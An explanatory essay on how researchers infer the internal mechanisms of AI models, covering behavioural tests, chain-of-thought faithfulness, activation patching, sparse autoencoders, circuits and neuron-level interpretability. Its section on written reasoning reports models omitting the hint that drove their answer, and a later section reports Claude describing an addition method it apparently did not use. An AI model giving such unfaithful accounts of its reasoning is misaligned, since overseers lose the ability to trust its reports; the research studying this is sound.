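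Inferring mechanism from controlled changes in behaviour can take many years. In 2007 a group of psychologists reported that six-month-old babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. A member of the first group replied in 2015 with objections to the new puppet show, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference. This work spanned 17 years, and few AI models stay in use for a tenth of that time.

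Mitchell's group tested whether models solve visual puzzles by the rules their designers intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles in the style of Chollet's coloured grids, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had earlier reported that GPT-4 solved 25% of these puzzles. In the new study, three reasoning models received the grids as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and had to produce the final grid and state the rule. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

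| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, numbers stand for colours and the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's stated rule was to take the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. If the row is 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If someone recolours the middle square so that the row is 2, 9, 8, the intended rule gives 9 and Claude's gives 8. The numbers were only supposed to be labels, so a rule that depends on their order is likely to fail when the labels change. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments on Chollet's original puzzles which suggest that models rely too much on the standard numbering.

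The comparison with people is less reliable than the table suggests. People saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used the order of the numbers. For about 19% of their correct grids, the rule they gave was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those grids came from unintended rules, the figure for people would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller than 20 points.

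When the models received pictures, their scores instead understated their ability to find the rule. With programming tools, o3 produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Its score was low partly because it often had trouble reading the picture, for example in working out the size of the grid.

This reading of the results assumes that the stated rules describe how the models found their answers. The grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, so the rule is a good guide to what the model would do with a similar grid. However, a model could still have found the answer some other way and written a matching rule afterwards.

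### Written reasoning as evidence

The chain of thought that a model writes before its answer is also an output, though it looks like a fuller record of mechanism. A controlled change can test whether it leaves something out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the reason, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%, so in most cases the reasoning omitted the probable cause of the switch.

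Other experiments altered the reasoning itself. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study which found that, in openly available models, 30% to 60% of reasoning steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. A 2024 study at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found that replacing correct reasoning with irrelevant text did not make a model worse at one formal task.

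A step can have no effect on the answer and still be an accurate record, as when someone checks a sum and finds it was right. The result with the dots is harder to explain this way, because the dots record nothing. It suggests that on some tasks a model benefits from the extra computation rather than from the words.

In 2025, METR replied to findings like Anthropic's. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so it is not surprising that its written reasoning often omits the hint. When METR changed the hints so that a model had to work through several steps to benefit from them, those steps nearly always appeared in the text. Written reasoning can therefore be good evidence about work that a model can't do without it, but poor evidence about small influences on an easy choice. If the text contains an intermediate result that the final answer appears to depend on, a tester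 can change that result and see whether the answer changes too.

Outsiders often can't run this check on the leading models. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning. When an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, the company released a rewritten summary. Older results may also no longer apply. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the failures in Apple's puzzle experiments came from a quirk of training that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have, and suggested revisiting those results.

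### Behavioural tests for agents

An AI agent also leaves a record of its actions. Cherep, Singh and Maes describe two customer-service agents that both get "satisfied" ratings. One asks questions and solves the problem, while the other immediately offers a full refund, which will cost the company more and may attract people with invented complaints.

Let S(π) be the score of an agent that follows policy π, and let φ(π) be a property of the policy that matters to the evaluator, such as its strategy. If two agents have S(π_A) = S(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), the evaluator cannot infer the property from the score. A behavioural test is a further measurement of the agents' actions, B, that differs whenever φ differs. For customer-service agents, B could be how conversation length changes with the difficulty of the complaint. An agent that follows a refund script will have equally short conversations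 about a late parcel and a disputed bill.

The definition describes what a good test would achieve, but not how to find one. An evaluator first has to decide which property matters and guess how it would show up in an agent's actions. The paper's scenarios are invented, but it also cites a working example from the same researchers. They built software that intercepts web pages before they reach a shopping agent and changes one thing, such as a product's price, its rating or a message nudging the buyer towards it. Agents built on leading models were far more sensitive to all of these changes than human shoppers were, which the researchers could not have learned by counting completed purchases.

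Cherep, Singh and Maes would keep ordinary benchmarks for cases where the score identifies the property. They expect behavioural tests to complement research on a model's internals, which would explain what produces the patterns found in the tests.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system that performs almost perfectly leaves few errors to study, so researchers may need to give it a different task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a neural network that predicted the positions of planets. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences, and its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

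The network could have succeeded by using a method like Johannes Kepler's or one like Isaac Newton's. Kepler predicted planets' positions from the fact that their orbits are ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Both methods predict positions well, but only Newton's gives the force. The researchers therefore gave the network the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, trained it a little further and tested whether it could predict the force at the remaining points. A network that already used Newton's law should have done this well with so little extra training, but this network's predictions were poor.

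The researchers then trained the model on forces from thousands of other solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. As a control, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The search and the data were therefore good enough to find the law if the model's predictions had followed it.

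The same study looked at networks that were trained on the board game Othello and mostly produced legal moves. After further training to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced boards that contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. They seemed to retain the information needed to predict a legal move and lose some of the other information about the board.

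Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the other values without being told that they were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test shows that they failed to recognise where it applied. Further training shows what a network tends to learn next, so the orbit network might likewise contain something like a force without using it for the new task.

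### Accounts that fit the same behaviour

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the form of its input. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead. They trained some networks to predict a planet's next position from the previous 100 positions and others from only the last two. Both kinds learned to predict orbits, but those given 100 positions were more accurate.

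Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, but the force only roughly, from the activations of a network that used 100 positions. The reverse was true of a network that used two. The first network, which resembled Kepler, was more accurate, so anyone who took accuracy as a sign of having found the deeper law would have picked the wrong network.

A behavioural test might still distinguish these two networks. Suppose a passing star knocks a planet onto a new path. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions should make bad predictions until the old positions drop out of its input, while one that uses the force and the last two positions should recover almost at once. Liu's experiments used only ordinary elliptical orbits, but someone could try this test.

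Other accounts can predict the same behaviour however the tester changes the task. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that this was true of theories of mental images. People in Shepard and Metzler's experiment may have rotated something like a picture in their minds, or they may have stored a description of where each block was and updated it a few degrees at a time. Updating the description would also take longer for larger angles, and defenders of this account could choose the size and speed of the steps to fit any recorded reaction times.

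## How a mechanism is found inside a model

Anderson's problem is less serious for neural networks than for people. A researcher who has a copy of a network can record every number it computes, change one of them, and run the network again on the same input. No experiment on a human brain allows nearly this much access. Mechanistic interpretability uses this access to identify mechanisms inside a network and test them by intervening.

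Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list in each layer. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons, which processes each token's list separately. Both add their output to the list. At the end, the model turns the last token's list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. If one token's logit is 3 higher than another's, the first token is about 20 (e³) times as probable as the second.

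Researchers have several ways to get from these numbers to an account of the steps.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from many inputs, with a label for each input | How accurately a simple formula predicts the label | The activations contain this information |
| Ablation | A model, some inputs and a part to remove | The change in the model's output | The part matters for these inputs |
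| Activation patching | Two similar inputs and a part | How far copying the part's value moves the output from one answer towards the other | The output depends on what this part carries about the difference |
| Sparse autoencoder | A great many activations, without labels | A set of recurring patterns, or features | A few features at a time roughly account for the activations |
| Circuit analysis | Results from the other methods on one task | A diagram of parts and connections | These parts produce the behaviour on the inputs tested |

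### Reading information from activations

To test whether a layer contains information about whether a sentence is in the past tense, a researcher can run the network on several thousand sentences and record the layer's activations h₁, h₂, …. The researcher then looks for weights that make w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b positive for past-tense sentences and negative for the rest. This formula is called a probe. If it also works on new sentences, the layer contains the information in a form that a simple weighted sum can extract.

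According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in networks' activations, including sentence length and grammatical categories. The survey cautions against reading too much into such findings, because a network can contain information that it never uses. For example, BERT could distinguish subjects from objects but ignored the difference on HANS.

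Some newer methods read activations without labels. Anthropic's Jacobian lens translates an intermediate layer's activations into words, based on how small changes in that layer affect the model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version in *Circuits Updates* that discards groups of activations with poor readouts. In their early tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

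### Removing a part

Ablation tests whether the network uses a part, much as Howe's experiments did with conventional programs. The researcher sets the part's activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and looks for a change in the output. The average is usually better. If a neuron's activation normally stays between 4 and 6, the rest of the network has never received a zero from it.

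Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", but fails to do so after some of its activations are ablated. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that those activations may have carried the information that the text is English, that it states a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum. Losing any of these could cause the failure.

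Ablation can also understate a part's importance, because other parts sometimes compensate. In one study, they made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer would lower the logit by only 0.3.

### Copying a value from one run to another

Activation patching changes one kind of information and keeps the rest. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and runs the model three times:

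1. On the clean prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, saving the activations.
2. On the corrupted prompt, about the Colosseum.
3. On the corrupted prompt again, but with one part's activations overwritten by those from the clean run.

If the third run produces "Paris", the part carries information about which landmark it is, and the answer depends on it.

To measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the difference between two logits, here "Paris" minus "Rome". The score is

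(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.2 in the patched run. The score is (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.8, so patching this part restores 80% of the effect. A score of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean result.

A patch's score depends on the measure used. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" in the three runs would be about 95%, 27% and 90%, and the same patch would score 92% when measured by probability. Probabilities bunch up near 100%, so they make a part that accounts for most of the effect appear to account for nearly all of it.

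The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum can reveal parts that deal with the landmark, but not parts that recognise a question about location, since the network uses those equally for both prompts. A researcher could find the parts that register the language by replacing the sentence with the same one in Italian. Some researchers instead corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its words. When Zhang and Nanda compared the methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as much as swapping the landmark did. They prefer swaps because noise may put the network into states that ordinary text never produces.

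A part can score 80% without contributing 80% of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, copying in the neuron's clean value restores "Prize" completely, because that value already includes the head's contribution. Copying in only the head's clean value has no effect, because the neuron also needs "Peace" and the second word is still wrong.

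Researchers can also copy a corrupted value into the clean run and check whether the output changes. In the Nobel circuit, this test shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. In circuits with redundant parts, the result is the opposite, because the other parts can still produce the output when one is corrupted.

| | The circuit needs both of two parts | Either part is enough |
|---|---|---|
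| Copy one part's clean value into the corrupted run | No effect | Restores the answer |
| Copy one part's corrupted value into the clean run | Breaks the answer | No effect |

A researcher who runs the experiment in only one direction can therefore miss important parts. Finding suitable pairs of prompts takes effort, though some datasets already contain them. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying models that score other models' answers. It uses the preferred and rejected answers in the scoring models' training data as pairs.

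### From parts to circuits

A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that together carry out a task. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that helps it complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The model correctly continues with "Mary".

One group of attention heads detects that "John" has appeared twice. Another group uses this to make later heads attend less to "John". The later heads, called name movers, copy the name they attend to into the answer. Zhang and Nanda found that, on average across 500 such sentences, 58% of the name movers' attention went to the right name.

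A researcher can patch a model's parts one at a time to find candidates for the circuit, then patch single connections to see which parts affect each other directly. To test the whole circuit, the researcher replaces the activations of everything outside it with values from sentences about other people. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough for the task. A circuit that includes most of the network would pass this test easily, so the circuit should also be small. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80% of the performance with 1% of the parts than 90% with 10%.

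### Splitting activations into features

A diagram of a model's parts helps only if someone can work out what each part does. Many neurons seemed to do several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, with each neuron being part of many patterns. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding and looked for the patterns instead.

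A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such patterns from recorded activations. It describes a layer's activations x as a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. There are usually many more patterns than neurons, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once as well as for reconstructing x badly. For a typical input, nearly all the f values are therefore zero. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

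In Anthropic's study of a small model, a rater scored neurons and features on a 14-point scale for how well they could be interpreted. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. But a feature's label, such as "Texas", can still be a wishful mnemonic like McDermott's UNDERSTAND, a name that assumes the part does what it is named for. The label is justified only if changing the feature has the effect that the label implies.

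Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested labels this way in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained 30 million features to stand in for the model's neurons, then drew graphs of how the features influenced one another on a given prompt. Each graph describes the model with these features substituted for its neurons, so they treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model.

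When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". It could have learned this as a single fact or worked out "Texas" first. The graph showed both a direct route from Dallas to Austin and a route through "Texas" features. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if Claude had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, and someone who knew only that Claude gets such questions right could not have predicted it.

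Internal evidence can also suggest an explanation that nobody had thought of, whereas Pfungst had to suspect that the questioners' faces mattered before he could test the idea. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise each line of rhyming verse until it needed a rhyme. Instead, when the first line ended with "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" active before Claude had begun the second. They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

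### A network that adds on a circle

The most complete early example of this kind of research is a study of a tiny network with one task, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 plus 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

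The network had learned to add by rotation. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, they are about 3.19° apart, so 100 is a turn of 318.6° and 50 is a turn of 159.3°. Together they make 477.9°. A full turn returns to the start, so the sum wraps around to 117.9°, the position of 37.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

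cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the size of one step around the circle. For every possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One circle would separate the answers poorly, because the right answer, 37, would score 1 and 38 would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, whose steps are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. If the five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2. No wrong answer can get the maximum score on any of the circles, because 113 is prime.

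Nanda and colleagues suspected a method like this when they saw that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves. They then found the sines and cosines in the neurons' activations and the same five frequencies in the weights that turn those activations into answers. Finally, they removed or replaced parts of the network and measured its loss.

| Change | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
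| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas of sines and cosines | 3% higher |
| Remove every frequency from the output except the five | 70% lower |
| Remove the ten patterns in the neurons' activations that carry the five frequencies | Rises to 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than chance without those ten patterns. The improvement in the third row shows that everything the explanation left out was slightly harmful noise.

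Knowing the mechanism helps explain how this network changed during training, though it doesn't help anyone predict the network's answers, because a tester can try all 12,769 pairs in moments. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, accuracy on new pairs stayed low, so someone watching only the test score would have seen no progress. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from versions of the network saved during this time. The later the version, the more this hurt performance on the training pairs, which means that the network was already replacing memorised answers with rotation. The test score jumped later, while training was removing what remained of the memorised answers.

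The researchers could tell which frequencies to look for only once they had the finished network, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come. The result also doesn't automatically apply to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in which networks trained with different settings learned quite different mechanisms for the same sums, although it argues that these mechanisms share a more abstract algorithm.

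Researchers have since found rotation in language models that nobody trained specifically to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out like a spring, and proposed that the models add by manipulating it. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a general-purpose part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circles. Goodfire introduces it with the question of which month comes six months after August.

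### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, using features for a number near 36 and another near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit, using a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Claude answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

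When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, then carrying the 1. They found no sign that it had used this method. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process that left it with no access to the steps.

Claude and the column program both use a small memorised table for single digits, but Claude never carries, so the two methods should go wrong in different ways. Someone who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 gets 85, and this mistake always makes the answer too low. If Claude's approximate path makes a poor estimate, the answer could be either 85 or 105, with the last digit still correct. A user could not learn from a test score of 98% which mistakes to expect in the other 2%.

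The same small mechanism also operates in tasks that no arithmetic benchmark would include. The "6 plus 9" feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude had apparently learned roughly when the journal began and added the volume number to get the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude's answer changed to 1998, as the explanation predicts.

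Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### The return to single neurons

The drawback of learned features is that the researcher studies a second model trained to imitate the first. In 2026 several groups went back to the network's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons described a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders did, and used the neurons to trace circuits directly.

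Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped find the best-known early examples of superposition but now thinks the field misread them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate directions. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these directions have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still unexplained.

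In this account, much of the apparent confusion in what neurons detect comes from their coming to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends heavily on judgement. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a researcher has to decide whether to count those responses and whether they are part of the same function. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change, but the two studies also measured different things, so the gap between their results does not measure progress.

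Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the author of a Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. A list of the texts that activate the neuron would obscure this single function. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

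They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still work out how the model recalls it, though not from any single neuron.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons are useful for prediction. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in another Qwen model and described each one in words. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description such as "mentions of Colorado" rules out most random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

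Tigges and colleagues also switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at any moment, an explanation of one prediction might be short. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many. This is consistent with the finding that most neurons have one main job, but it means that a complete explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is easy to read.

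Anthropic's interpretability team had worked for years towards complete explanations of this kind. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

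## How far claims about mechanism can be trusted

Researchers who explain a model's internals also choose which examples to show. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts, but they judged for themselves what was satisfying and said the figure was hard to pin down. They highlighted only successes, which they called existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample", because their tools reveal some mechanisms better than others.

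The chosen examples show that Claude used "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin" at least once, but not how often it works this way. In the poetry study, for example, the researchers found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. In the rest, Claude may have improvised the rhymes or planned them using features that the method failed to capture.

Low coverage also makes it less reassuring when a method finds nothing. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and has a method that would reveal it a quarter of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise wrote that if their methods found no problems, this would be very modest evidence of safety.

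The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. Some of their checks were still weaker than they looked, because the procedure holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. They therefore gave most weight to changes in Claude's answers, which could have contradicted the graph.

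### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 places and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 50 places will seem to respond even if none do.

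*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on an untrained BERT network with random weights. The researchers recorded its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for differences between positive and negative ones. Some correlations still passed the 5% significance threshold, and a probe could partly predict whether a sentence was positive.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because the activations do contain the information. A random network scrambles its input, but "wonderful" and "dreadful" still produce different activations, and a probe with labelled examples can learn to tell them apart even though the network makes no use of the distinction. A probe on a trained network can also mislead. For instance, it may seem to detect parts of speech when it is detecting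 how common each word is.

A control for this is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If training made no difference, the trained network would score higher than all of 20 random copies only 1 time in 21, or just under 5%.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then judged whether the highlighted words in a text matched it. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was clearer for the smallest models.

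The scores did not reflect a difference between the features in the trained and random networks. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. A feature for the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and check, but a network can have one without learning anything. The score shows how well a description fits a feature, but not whether the feature is part of something the network learned to do.

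*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomizes part of the autoencoder instead of the model. It compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some random weights stayed fixed during training or could change only within limits.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Describing features in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
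| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training can change the "partly random" patterns more than that label suggests. In the version that did best at reconstruction, each pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This still allows a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with a direction at right angles to the starting point. The comparison shows that a severe restriction on what the autoencoder can learn barely affects its scores on these tests, but not that random patterns are as good as learned ones.

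The same researchers also made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known patterns, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns, almost all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. With a real model, nobody has a list of the true patterns, so a researcher could measure how much variation an autoencoder accounts for but not how many of the patterns it recovers.

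### Features that depend on the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an autoencoder starts training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their seed. When two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one had a close match in the other. For a much smaller model, the figure was 42%.

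Many of the unmatched features had convincing descriptions. One seemed to detect abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the second run produced no similar feature. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder would have had no reason to doubt this feature and could not have known about the features that another seed would have produced.

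Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report partly reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs, though they defined a match more loosely than Paulo and Belrose did. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing some of the stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to detect word fragments or punctuation.

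As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the space of possible activations in every run. Different runs can divide the same region into different features and still describe it correctly. The seed may therefore matter little for studying what the region as a whole does, but an explanation that depends on a single feature needs a check that the feature reappears in runs with other seeds.

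Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model and stay the same however the analysis starts. Descriptions of neurons still need the comparison with random networks.

### One network with 45,543 explanations

Activation patching and similar experiments change the network and are meant to rule out false explanations of how it works, but several explanations can pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations that passed in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

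The main example was a network that had learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it can check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the right output for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

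The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They could interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two known algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when the researchers swapped activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

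Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000.

However, XOR is unusually easy to match because a circuit needs to get only four cases right, so many can do so by accident. When the researchers trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. The rotation account of modular addition had to fit 12,769 pairs of numbers as well as the network's weights, so a rival would be far harder to find. Some of the 85 circuits may also be real alternatives within the network, just as an aircraft that can fly on either of its two engines has two sufficient mechanisms.

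The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because swapping activations is a stricter test than removing parts, and it still did not identify a single algorithm. A fixed set of internal experiments, like a fixed set of outputs, can therefore be consistent with several mechanisms, though more varied interventions can narrow the choice.

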